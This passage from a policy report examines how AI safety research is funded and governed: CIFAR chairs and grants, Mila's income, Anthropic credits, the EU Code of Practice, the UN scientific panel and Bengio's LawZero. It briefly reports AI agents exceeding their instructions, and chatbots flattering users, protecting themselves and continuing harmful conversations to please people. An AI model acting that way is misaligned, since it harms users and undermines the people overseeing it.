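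In its agreement with CIFAR, the government wanted the research to give policymakers useful knowledge about AI safety, and the guidance is the clearest example so far of research that does this. It also shows how much the subject had changed since February 2025, when the co-directors put known harms ahead of more distant dangers. By the autumn of 2026, agents that exceeded their instructions had become a known harm. It is too early to tell whether organisations will follow the advice.

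### Small projects for senior people, and a way in for others

The awards give the most established researchers little to lead. Bengio's C$100,000 is less than half of what his Canada CIFAR AI Chair was worth each year, and he would probably have pursued the idea without it. Régis and Papernot have more influence over Canadian safety research as co-directors than any grant holder does. The Solution Networks come closest to giving academics a team and enough time to use it, but CIFAR did not choose a chair to direct either of them.

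The institutes seem to offer steadier positions. Gandrabur at Mila and Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac at Amii run safety teams as staff and don't have to compete for a new grant each year. That may be a better use of public money than another project for a famous professor, but it makes it more important to know what CIFAR pays the institutes and how it judges their work.

The record on newcomers is mixed. Nine of the ten leads on CIFAR's 2025 Catalyst Grants held chairs, and the tenth, Bagheri, had a chair on his team. The co-directors said when the grants were announced that they were "supporting emerging scholars", but these were mostly the postdocs, of whom there could be at most 20. Some postdocs did become visible themselves. For example, Lefaivre Škopac named James Benoit, a postdoctoral fellow, alongside Taylor and Park when she listed Amii's Catalyst projects.

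In a change from earlier rounds, none of the eight leads in the 2026 round held a chair, and seven had no listed tie to a national institute. The leads included the psychologist Michael Inzlicht and the economist Jesse Perla, whose fields had contributed little to the programme until then. CIFAR's scoring made this easier, because the Research Council and outside experts gave 35 per cent of the marks for potential impact on society and only 15 per cent for the applicants' research record.

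Bagheri won a Catalyst Grant and then co-directed a network, while Jin leads an Alignment Project award and is a partner on Ratto's project. These repeat appearances could mean that the pool of applicants is small, or that CIFAR is giving promising people another chance to build on their work. Continued support would be welcome, because a scholar who spends a year or two on safety and then finds no further money will probably go back to other subjects.

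There is little outside assessment of the programme. *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota, 2024), published when the institute was a month old, urged it to put the gravest global risks first, such as loss of control, and to include social scientists and lawyers. CIFAR has acted more on the second request than the first. The 2026 Catalyst round and the courts network brought in those disciplines, but the contribution to the Alignment Project, the part of the programme most clearly about controlling advanced AI, is less than a quarter of the announced money. Counting a few Catalyst Grants, including Bengio's and McIlraith's, would raise that share to about 30 per cent.

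CIFAR's own review of 2025 does not fill the gap. Its headline figures, as Davidson reported them, measure what went into the programme, namely the money, the projects and the more than 55 experts involved. Nobody could fairly have expected much more after one year, when the networks were two months old. The 2026 grant holders must report their main findings to CIFAR after their first year, by about spring 2027. If CIFAR publishes those reports, outsiders will be able to judge the research itself.

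## Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and the core funding of Mila

Most of the scientists who won CIFAR's first safety grants already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which the federal government began funding in 2017, seven years before it set up a safety institute. The government also helped fund the institutes where the chairs worked, including Mila. Ministers did not set this money aside for AI safety, but without it Canada would probably have had fewer experts to consult when they became interested in the subject.

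### How a chair works

Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute nominate researchers for the chairs, and international reviewers assess the nominations, according to CIFAR's *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80* (2019). A professor therefore needs the support of one of the institutes, whose recruitment plans largely determine which subjects get chairs. Research Money's *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs* reported that the first cohort's reviewers included scientists from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and Facebook. These companies were competing with Canadian universities for the same people, although few scientists elsewhere knew the field as well.

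The money pays for direct research costs, such as equipment and graduate students' salaries, and includes a personal stipend. The term is five years, according to *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Brooks, 2025). Holders must belong to one of the three institutes and are expected to train students, but they choose their own research. When Facebook was a partner in the 2019 round, CIFAR stressed that two of the new chairs would have "total research independence".

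CIFAR can renew a chair for another five years. *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed pan-Canadian AI strategy* (Hemmadi, 2023) reported the first renewals under the strategy's second phase, for seven professors at the Vector Institute. Renewal now seems common, as Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* lists 14 professors reappointed by CIFAR in a year and only one new appointment. Papernot, who co-directs the safety programme, told CIFAR (2025) after his own renewal that it had played an essential role in his research group's growth.

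The federal government's own evaluators viewed the scheme favourably. In ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), 85 per cent of the chairs surveyed valued the freedom to recruit researchers and students. Interviewees said stable, flexible funding let researchers change subject quickly, and gave AI safety as an example. Forty-two per cent of chairs said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but most of the others said their work would have been smaller, later or worse.

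### From 29 chairs to 143

The strategy began with C$125 million for 2017 to 2022. The 2021 budget added C$443.8 million for the decade to 2031, including C$162.2 million to attract and keep academics and C$185 million to help businesses use and sell AI. CIFAR's priorities for the chairs in this second phase were health, energy and the environment, fundamental science and the responsible use of AI (Sandusky, 2022, *CIFAR, Amii and the Vector Institute name eight new Canada CIFAR AI*). Responsible use is the closest of these to safety, but it also covers many other topics.

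| Date | Number of chairs |
|---|---|
| First cohort | 29 |
| December 2019 | 80 |
| 2021–22 | 113 |
| 2022–23 | 121 |
| 2023–24 | 129 |
| May 2026 | 143 |

On 21 May 2026 CIFAR (2026) announced C$24 million for 42 new and renewed chairs. BetaKit reported 20 new appointments and 22 renewals, but CIFAR's list of names has 22 new appointments and 20 renewals. Amii received 32 of the 42 chairs, including 20 of the 22 new ones. Mila received five renewals and no new chairs.

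The average is about C$571,000 per chair. Hemmadi (2026), in *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*, confirmed that the terms run for five years, to 2031, so the average is about C$114,000 a year. Dividing the programme's overall budget of C$162.2 million by ten years and 143 chairs gives almost the same figure, about C$113,000. Individual chairs may receive more or less.

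The first 29 chairs shared C$30 million, or just over C$1 million each, and Bengio's was worth C$1.25 million over five years. The average has fallen by almost half, before adjusting for inflation, as the programme has grown. A chair at the new average is still worth nearly six times as much as one of the C$100,000 Catalyst Grants that CIFAR's safety programme awarded in 2025, and its holder doesn't have to write a new proposal every year.

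### The institutes ask for more

In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes wrote to Solomon, the AI minister, asking for C$434 million. Hemmadi obtained the proposal through an access to information request and reported it in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy* (2026). The largest part, C$186 million, would have extended the chairs programme to 2036. The rest was for helping companies adopt AI (C$108 million), a fund to invest in scientists' start-ups (C$75 million) and the cost of running the strategy (C$65 million).

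The institutes warned that after March 2026 Canada would have "no instrument in place for additional AI talent recruitment". Academics often look for jobs a year ahead, so a funding gap does damage before the money runs out. The institutes pointed to professors who had left for xAI, ETH Zurich and MIT. They wrote that competition for researchers had reached a "fever pitch", according to paNOW's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (2026).

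The institutes stood to receive the money, but independent evidence supports their concern. ISED's evaluators cited rankings by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, in which Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10 per cent in 2019 to 3 per cent in 2022. Canada dropped from second place to sixth while the number of chairs was rising. The evaluators attributed this to faster growth in other countries. It could also mean that chairs do little to keep researchers from taking better-paid jobs, or that Canada would have fallen further without them. The survey can't settle the question because it covered only people who had taken chairs, 61 per cent of whom had considered a post abroad.

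The government left the request out of its November 2025 budget. In May 2026, Solomon announced C$24 million, which he presented as a new investment but which was the last of the money set aside in 2021. CIFAR's Elissa Strome told Hemmadi that existing chairs had funding until at least March 2027, so a prompt extension would leave "no gap".

In June 2026 the government promised roughly 70 more chairs, BetaKit reported. At the average funding per chair in the May round, they would cost about C$40 million, much less than the C$186 million the institutes wanted, although that figure also covered renewing existing chairs.

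CIFAR named six more chairs in November, according to McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. One of them, AJung Moon, develops ways to test whether AI-powered robots are safe before people use them.

### How many chairs work on safety

CIFAR does not sort its chairs by whether they work on safety, so the number who do has to be estimated. Of the first 100 names, in alphabetical order, on CIFAR's online list in July 2026, 13 direct its safety programme, have led one of the programme's projects or belong to one of its research networks. Another three, David Duvenaud, Roger Grosse and David Krueger, are well known for safety research outside the programme. At that rate of 16 in 100, about 23 of the 143 chairs would work on safety.

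Ten of the 16 qualify only because they joined one of the programme's projects, sometimes for a single year. The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik, for example, also does much other research. Excluding all ten leaves six in 100, or about nine of the 143. This is probably too strict, because it excludes Zhijing Jin, who works on two of the projects. The true number is likely to be between nine and 23. Alphabetical order is unrelated to a person's subject, but the sample is so small that a few names either way would change the result.

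The remaining six are the clearest leaders. Bengio and Krueger, at the Université de Montréal, work on the risks of advanced AI. Duvenaud and Grosse, at the University of Toronto, study how to keep powerful systems under control, and CIFAR also lists Anthropic among Grosse's affiliations. The other two, Régis and Papernot, direct the safety programme.

At about C$114,000 a year each, nine to 23 chairs would cost C$1 million to C$2.6 million a year. CIFAR's C$27 million for its safety programme works out at roughly C$6 million a year. The chairs therefore add a useful amount of public money to Canadian safety research that does not appear in the safety institute's budget. Even the lower estimate overstates safety funding in one respect, because it counts each chair's full funding and most chairholders also do other work.

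Bengio very probably still holds a chair. His original award ended in 2023, but CIFAR listed him as a chair in July 2026, so it must have renewed the award. The amount of the renewal does not seem to be public. If it also lasts five years, it will end around 2028. CIFAR's list is not completely reliable, as it omits Hugo Larochelle, Mila's scientific director, whose chair CIFAR had renewed two months earlier, and leaves LawZero out of Bengio's affiliations.

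### Where Mila's money comes from

Mila reported total income of C$57.2 million in its 2024–25 report. In July 2025 it declared C$21.2 million of government funding in a federal lobbying registration, which The IJF, a Canadian investigative newsroom, has published. These figures suggest that a little over a third of Mila's income came from government, although they may not cover exactly the same months.

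| Source | Amount | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR (mostly federal money) | C$7.9 million | 14% |
| ISED | C$5.9 million | 10% |
| Government of Quebec | C$7.2 million | 13% |
| National Research Council and City of Montréal | C$0.2 million | Under 1% |
| Everything else | C$35.9 million | 63% |

"Everything else" includes contracts with companies, rent, donations and foreign public money, such as the UK's payments for the Report. It also includes past grants for buildings and computers, which accountants count as income gradually. Some of that money originally came from governments, so Mila depends on the state more than the table shows.

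ISED's evaluators put the non-federal share of Mila's revenue at 53 per cent, which leaves 47 per cent from the federal government. Applied to 2024–25 revenue, that would be about C$27 million, almost twice the C$13.9 million that the table lists from federal bodies and CIFAR. The evaluators may have used different years or counted capital grants differently. The federal government probably provides between a quarter and a half of Mila's income, and Quebec at least an eighth.

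The federal government pays Mila partly to help businesses. From 2021 to 2026, Mila, Vector and Amii shared C$60 million, up to C$20 million each, to help companies use AI and to turn research into products. The government also expected each institute to raise half its revenue from non-federal sources, a target that Mila and Vector met and Amii narrowly missed. This gives the institutes a good reason to seek corporate clients, who are more likely to pay for a useful product than for research on how AI might escape human control.

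Federal money also pays for equipment that safety researchers can use alongside other researchers. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's grant records list an agreement with Mila for a computing cluster running from 2025–26 to 2028–29. Most steps of an earlier federal project to expand academic computing were one to two years late.

### Donors and Anthropic

Private donors were funding safety research at Mila before CIFAR named its first chairs. In July 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a US$2.4 million grant over four years for technical research on the risks of advanced AI, with US$1.6 million for Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal and the rest for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill (Open Philanthropy, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017).

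Bengio's part of the grant averaged US$400,000 a year, more than his chair later paid him, although he shared the money with co-investigators. The grant came six years before the date he gives for his turn towards safety. Donors were willing to fund safety research by a leading academic when no Canadian government programme was dedicated to it, but the grant doesn't show that they changed his mind.

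Open Philanthropy later recommended another US$2 million over two years for Mila's safety research and US$50,000 for a workshop on human-level AI (Open Philanthropy, *Mila AI Safety Research*). Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists a further C$295,900 for a project on whether AI systems could be conscious and deserve moral consideration. The four grants total about US$4.7 million.

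Mila's 2024–25 report also says the institute secured nearly C$2 million in donations that year for Bengio's work on AI safety and public policy. That is about 3.5 per cent of the institute's income, but nearly eight times what his chair originally paid each year. If donors promised the money over several years, the gap between the donations and the chair's annual funding is smaller. These figures exclude LawZero. Mila kept LawZero's C$2.6 million in spending, and the revenue to cover it, out of its main accounts.

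In July 2026, Anthropic committed to giving Mila, Amii, Vector and five universities and hospitals C$1 million each in credits for using Claude, its AI model, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. The company said it would have no control over the direction of the research or its findings.

That promise deals with the most obvious danger, but researchers can spend the credits only on Anthropic's models, which gives them a reason to study Claude instead of a competitor's system. This may be a fair exchange for safety research, since testing a leading model is often too expensive for academics. But the credits don't let researchers examine a model's inner workings, and they probably cost Anthropic less than their face value. A scientist who publishes an unflattering finding about Claude may also wonder whether the institute's credits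 will be renewed, whatever the company has promised.

### What general funding does for safety

CIFAR announced in May 2026 that it had renewed the chairs of Duvenaud and Jeff Clune. Duvenaud works on AI safety. Clune had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that investors valued at US$4 billion and that is trying to build AI that improves itself. Many safety researchers consider self-improving AI among the most dangerous things anyone could build. The programme rewards strong research, and it funds people on both sides of that question.

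Of the first 100 chairs on CIFAR's list, 13 have a company among their affiliations, including DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cohere and Anthropic. Some entries are out of date (one still names Google Brain, which Google merged into another unit in 2023), but close ties to industry are normal among chairs. These ties don't make someone a worse scientist, and Grosse's link to Anthropic may well help his safety research. But they mean that a general programme can't provide a group of experts whose independence from AI companies people can take for granted.

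Chair holders can change subject, as Bengio did. This freedom has helped safety research, which an official choosing priorities in 2017 would probably have passed over. But serious safety work requires hiring engineers and buying computing power, and C$114,000 a year pays for about two postdoctoral researchers. Chair holders who want to lead a large team have to find the rest of the money elsewhere, and donors were often the most willing to provide it.

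The government could reserve some of its 70 new chairs for safety. Ten would cost about C$5.7 million over five years at the May round's average per chair, roughly a fifth of what CIFAR received for its whole safety programme. Researchers might relabel existing work to qualify, though, or officials might define safety too narrowly. The institutes could get much the same result by nominating more safety researchers themselves. They already steer their choices towards particular kinds of researcher. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, told Hemmadi that its recent recruitment had concentrated on people from outside computer science who could apply AI to their own fields.

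## Expert roles at the European Union and the United Nations

Canada's programmes mostly give academics money for research, while the EU and the UN have given them a part in writing official documents. Bengio has held a post at each organisation. Both invited applications, whereas a British minister chose him directly to chair the Report.

### The academics who drafted the EU's code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose AI began to apply a year later. Companies that make general-purpose models must follow rules on transparency and copyright. Those whose models could cause harm on a very large scale must also assess and reduce the risks. Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, a voluntary document companies can follow to show they comply with the law.

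The European Commission's AI Office, which organised the drafting, began looking for participants on 30 July 2024. Experts who wanted to lead the work had until 25 August to apply, according to Euronews (2024). The office appointed 13 of them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups.

According to the European Commission's overview of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office selected the chairs from interested independent experts. The overview does not name the chairs, but the code's third draft does. Bengio signed this draft, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), as chair of Working Group 3. In *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the auditing firm BABL AI described his group's subject as technical risk mitigation, meaning ways to make the models themselves less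 dangerous.

Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on how companies manage risk internally, was a member of the European Parliament before she became a fellow at Stanford University.

The chairs wrote the drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants, including AI developers, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics, could comment on them. Participants could speak at working group meetings or send written comments within two weeks. The European Commission counted 354 written submissions on the first draft, or about 27 for each chair and vice-chair. The chairs and vice-chairs had five weeks between the first and second drafts, so they probably couldn't reply to every submission in detail.

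Companies that make general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission explained that the code was mainly for these companies, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. Such workshops are a reasonable way to find out whether a proposed safeguard would work, but the Commission's timetable shows no equivalent for civil society groups.

The chairs controlled the text only until they handed it over. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then had to assess it, and the Commission could choose whether to approve it formally. Officials had planned to present the final version from May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. That left companies less than a month before the rules applied.

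Companies had pressed for a delay in enforcing the rules, but the Commission refused. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that it was still unclear whether the Commission and member states would endorse the code. Both endorsed it on 1 August.

The Commission does not mention a fee for the chairs in its overview. It may have paid them, covered only their expenses or relied on their employers to give them time for the work. Pay matters because a professor on a university salary can afford to volunteer for ten months more easily than someone at a small charity.

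The work was also much closer to policymaking than the Report is, because the EU code was meant to set out what companies should do. Bengio did both jobs at once, and the Report's first full edition came out in January 2025, between the code's second and third drafts. One person can do both, but a company that disliked the code could easily have cited his role in it as a reason to question the Report.

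He also launched LawZero five weeks before the Commission published the final code. LawZero works on technical safeguards, the subject of his working group, and a code that expects companies to have good safeguards makes that research more valuable. There is no sign that he steered the text towards his own methods, and hundreds of participants could have objected if he had.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

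The UN took longer to set up its own scientific panel. An advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023 proposed the panel. Member states agreed to it in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and then spent 11 months settling its terms. The General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish an annual summary of research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Like the Report, the summary must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest when nominated,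 and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. Guterres recommended the 40 names to the General Assembly as a single list, after giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. This process was much more open than the UK's appointment of Bengio, but one official still chose the names, and he had to keep 193 governments reasonably satisfied.

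The General Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The Assembly held a recorded vote only because the US had asked for one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The US had let the founding resolution pass by consensus less than six months earlier.

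Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The only Russian on the panel is Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank. The British representative urged members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The UK had published such procedures for the Report three months after the Bletchley summit.

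On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Spain, which had led the negotiations on the resolution together with Costa Rica, hosted the first in-person meeting in April, according to La Moncloa (2026), the Spanish prime minister's office.

At least 26 of the 40 members work mainly at universities, according to the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. Seven work mainly for companies, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Companies reviewed the Report but did not help to write it, whereas company employees on the UN panel are authors with the same standing as the other members.

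### Unpaid members and a borrowed secretariat

The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* states that members are unpaid. Their employers therefore bear most of the cost of their time, which is easier for Google than for a university in a poor country. The resolution encourages donors to help with travel for people from developing countries, but travel usually costs much less than several weeks of a professor's work.

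The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to provide this support "within existing resources", so the panel received no new budget. Those resources are unreliable because some member states pay their contributions late or not in full. Guterres opened the panel's launch briefing by discussing the UN's finances.

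Governments, companies and foundations can also make voluntary contributions, which the UN must disclose. A company could therefore help to fund a panel that assesses its products. Disclosure is a useful safeguard, but it would not remove the potential conflict of interest, particularly if the company also employed a panel member.

Spain had already given the same UN office €3 million. *Spain signs agreement with the UN to establish a division* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2025) links the money to an office in Valencia and to cooperation on AI governance. The sum is about two and a half times the value of the UK's published contracts for the Report. But the agreement came three months before the panel existed, and Spain did not present the money as funding for the panel, so it is fairer to say that Spain strengthened the office that now supports the panel than that it paid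 for the panel's work.

The secretariat helps with logistics and other tasks at the panel's request but does not direct the science, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they were independent of the United Nations, governments and companies.

The table sets out how the three roles differ.

| | Chair of the Report | Chair of an EU working group | Co-chair of the UN panel |
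|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the choice | A UK minister | The AI Office | The panel's 40 members |
| Open applications | No | Yes | Yes, for membership |
| Length | One year at a time | About ten months | Up to three years |
| Pay | Not public | Not stated in the Commission's overview | None |
| Staff | Writers at the UK's expense | Support from the AI Office | UN secretariat |
| Final say on the text | The chair | Chairs drafted it; the Commission and member states decided whether to endorse it | The members together |

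Bengio has the most power as chair of the Report. His most secure term is at the UN, but he is one of 40 authors there and did not choose the others.

### The first UN report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting where governments discuss the panel's findings. The report covers seven areas: AI's scientific progress, its use in fields such as health and farming, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, personal wellbeing and child safety, and how organisations manage AI. Its main message is that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do, and that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It also documents how concentrated the technology is. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals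 a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

Ressa told reporters that the members had written the preliminary report in about a month and a half, using figures up to May. She described it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because all 40 members had to agree and the most disputed findings needed the most evidence (United Nations, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*). These requirements make the report's warnings harder to dismiss as one chair's opinion, but a serious risk with little evidence may get less space than some members think it deserves.

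Several journalists at the launch asked why the panel had made no recommendations, such as creating an international body to test models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized". When a reporter compared the panel with the UN's climate panel, Bengio cited the political arguments over that body's summaries as a reason to keep evidence separate from policy.

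Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors questioned the panel's independence in an article published in Tech Policy Press a week after the launch. The article, which Tanner and colleagues include in their reading list, has a title claiming that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea.

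### Two reports on some of the same risks

The United Nations says in its FAQ that the panel fills a gap "that no existing body currently addresses", and contrasts it with one-off reports and temporary initiatives. This is exaggerated, because the Report had already appeared in two full editions when the UN panel first met, and the UN itself had nominated a member of the Report's Expert Advisory Panel. The claim is true only in the narrow sense that the Report is not a standing body and does not have to cover AI's benefits.

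Participants at a July 2026 meeting of policy experts thought that discussions of AI risk in different forums were converging, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's report, according to Tanner and colleagues. Both reports cover jobs, biological threats, people's autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, and both find that developers lack good ways to measure and reduce risks before release. Both also use the idea of an "evidence dilemma", which appeared in the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report 17 months before the UN panel used it.

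This is partly a good sign, since two groups with different members and rules reached similar conclusions. But the groups are not fully independent, because Bengio led both, and several people from Mila, which employed the Report's writers, also contributed to the UN report.

The UN panel's report is broader than the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio narrowed to emerging risks. Since then, the panel has been the better source on subjects such as the environment and human rights, and it plans briefs on the environment and child safety. The two reports compete mainly on the risks of the most advanced systems.

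### The search for a permanent home

In January 2025, the UK government promised to run the Report's secretariat until the participating countries agree on a permanent home. It named the UN's Global Digital Compact and the network of AI safety institutes among the forums that would inform the choice. Clara Chappaz, then France's AI minister, said the work "must be perpetuated in the long term" but did not say where it should be based.

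The countries have not announced a decision. The UN panel's founding resolution does not mention the Report or provide for the panel to take it over.

The UN is the most obvious candidate to host the Report because it now has a secretariat for scientific assessments of AI, and nearly every country is a member. But moving there would tie the Report to an organisation that has money problems and is changing leadership. The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of the UN panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that begins in 2027. It has not yet committed to any Dialogue after the 2027 meeting, although panel members are appointed until February 2029.

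The network of institutes has more technical expertise, and its members test AI models themselves. But it began with only nine countries and the EU, without China, which has a seat on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel. Moving the Report there could also make its scientists look less independent, since the network consists of government bodies.

The series of AI summits, which has moved from Bletchley to Seoul, Paris and Delhi, is a third possible home for the Report, but it has no permanent staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), by Velasco, Schuler and 12 colleagues including Bengio, criticises the series for its "ad hoc secretariat" and agendas that depend on the host. It calls for a more durable secretariat and for technical meetings alongside the large public ones. Such a secretariat would be a natural place for the Report, though the paper's summary does not propose this.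 Hosts are in place until 2028, which gives governments some time to create one.

Each option would solve a different problem, and none is ready. Until the countries choose, the Report depends on the UK.

### One body or two

Nobody prominent seems to have argued publicly for merging the Report with the UN panel, but the case is easy to make. A small country with a handful of officials working on AI now receives two long assessments a year and has to work out whether any differences between them reflect new evidence or different authors. The same experts have to find time for both. A single report would also reach further, because the UN panel's members come from all five UN regions, whereas almost all the Report's writers work in Europe or North America.

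The Report has already lost American support, so a merger would not put that at risk. Other governments might find it harder to ignore a single assessment that all 193 countries had a chance to shape.

Before the UN panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued for two separate assessments in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The UN would run a broad assessment with member states closely involved, while a separate group of independent scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI, working faster and in more technical depth. They accepted that the UN could host both, but warned that putting one organisation in charge of the two might compromise the speed and focus of the narrower report. They also thought a purely scientific UN process might dilute its findings on risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from governments taking part.

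The UN panel is close to the design they warned against, because its scientists write the text and governments do not approve it. So far the results are better than they feared. The panel's central warning was about the gap between capabilities and safeguards, and it published its brief on the Hugging Face attack only about ten weeks after the event.

The argument about speed has also become weaker. The Report's interim version came out about six months after the Bletchley summit, while the UN needed 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to a preliminary report. But the UN spent most of that time negotiating the terms and choosing members, which it will not have to repeat every year. The members published less than five months after the General Assembly appointed them.

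Bengio is best placed to defend having both the Report and the UN panel, since he justified the Report's narrower scope partly as a way to complement the panel. He has a stake in the question, as does Dennis, who later worked for the Report's secretariat, but there is still a good reason to agree with them for now. The General Assembly could change the panel's terms in 2027, and a British government could stop paying for the Report in any year, so governments that want a regular assessment are safer with both.

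Two reports are also more useful if they can disagree. A government that doubts the UN panel's account of loss of control, for example, would gain little from checking it against another report that the same person oversaw. The simplest way to make the Report a real second opinion would be for the UK to appoint a different chair for the third edition, which it could do before the permanent home is decided.

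## LawZero: a senior academic's institute funded by two governments

LawZero, the non-profit institute that Bengio launched in June 2025, aims to build AI that is "safe by design", meaning that safety comes from what a system learns to do, not from restrictions added afterwards. *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents* (McIntyre, 2025) listed algorithmic bias, deliberate misuse and loss of human control among the dangers LawZero hoped to reduce. The institute had about 40 staff in July 2026, and two months later Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million.

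Bengio directs the research. Sam Ramadori, the former head of the Montreal building-management start-up BrainBox AI, became co-president and executive director two weeks after the launch (Hemmadi, *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab*, 2025). The name LawZero comes from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose laws of robotics began with a ban on harming any person. Bengio told senators that Asimov later saw the need for a "law zero" to protect humanity as a whole (Senate of Canada, *Evidence*, 2026).

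### Why Bengio wanted a separate institute

Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, traced LawZero to early 2023, when ChatGPT's command of language alarmed Bengio. He became the lead signatory of an open letter that asked companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The companies did not stop, and in the spring of 2024 he began the work that became LawZero. He remained Mila's scientific director for about another year.

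Bengio told the senators that the leading companies see AI as a winner-take-all race, so none of them has enough incentive to build trustworthy models. That explains why he did not take his idea to a company, but not why he left the leadership of Mila, which is also a non-profit.

Mila said publicly that he wanted more time for safety research and AI governance. The nature of the work probably mattered too, because building one large AI system takes engineers who follow a common plan, a great deal of computing power and a director who can decide what everyone does next. Mila's professors choose their own subjects and supervise students, who need publishable results. Mila also has to court companies to meet its federal revenue target.

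LawZero and Mila are still close. LawZero's staff work on the second floor of Mila's headquarters, and LawZero appointed Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, to its board.

### How Scientist AI would work

Today's chatbots learn largely by imitating what people write, so they can pick up human habits such as flattery and self-protection. LawZero wants its system, Scientist AI, to learn what is true instead of what a person would probably say. It would learn from statements that are demonstrably true or false, according to Patriquin, and would have no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely an action proposed by another company's AI agent is to do harm, much like the monitor Bengio had in mind for his CIFAR project. Scientist AI would gain nothing from allowing or blocking the action, so it would have no reason to distort its estimate. Bengio told the senators that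 the most powerful current models can often foresee that a conversation will harm a vulnerable user, but continue because they have other goals, such as pleasing people. He added that humans can't check these decisions themselves because there are too many and they happen too fast.

Bengio and his co-authors argued in a June 2026 paper that a model built this way would be "epistemically honest". The governments are funding research whose main claim is still untested in public, and LawZero has not yet shown that it can turn the idea into a dependable product. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin in July that there were "multiple pathways" to a final product. The first would be a tool that attaches to existing models, and a complete rival to ChatGPT or Claude might follow. In its September announcement, LawZero wrote that Scientist AI was "expected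 to provide guardrails" for other companies' models, but cited no test results.

### The donors who paid first

LawZero started with about US$30 million from philanthropists, which Bengio expected to cover roughly 18 months of basic research. On that estimate the money would have run out around December 2026.

On 25 August 2025, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation for safety benchmarks and algorithms. The foundation has a broader interest in the work, because LawZero hopes Scientist AI will also help with scientific research and drug discovery. LawZero did not disclose the amount, but it told The Logic (*Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*) that it had now raised more than US$35 million. The grant was therefore probably worth about US$5 million, or less if other donors also gave that summer.

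By September 2026 Nvidia had joined LawZero's list of supporters, which still included launch donors such as Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn. LawZero did not say how much each had given. Nvidia differs from the other supporters because it sells chips to the companies whose models LawZero wants to restrain. Its support gives LawZero a link to the industry, though Nvidia can profit whichever approach to AI prevails.

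| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Launch donors | About US$30 million |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Not disclosed; total raised passed US$35 million |
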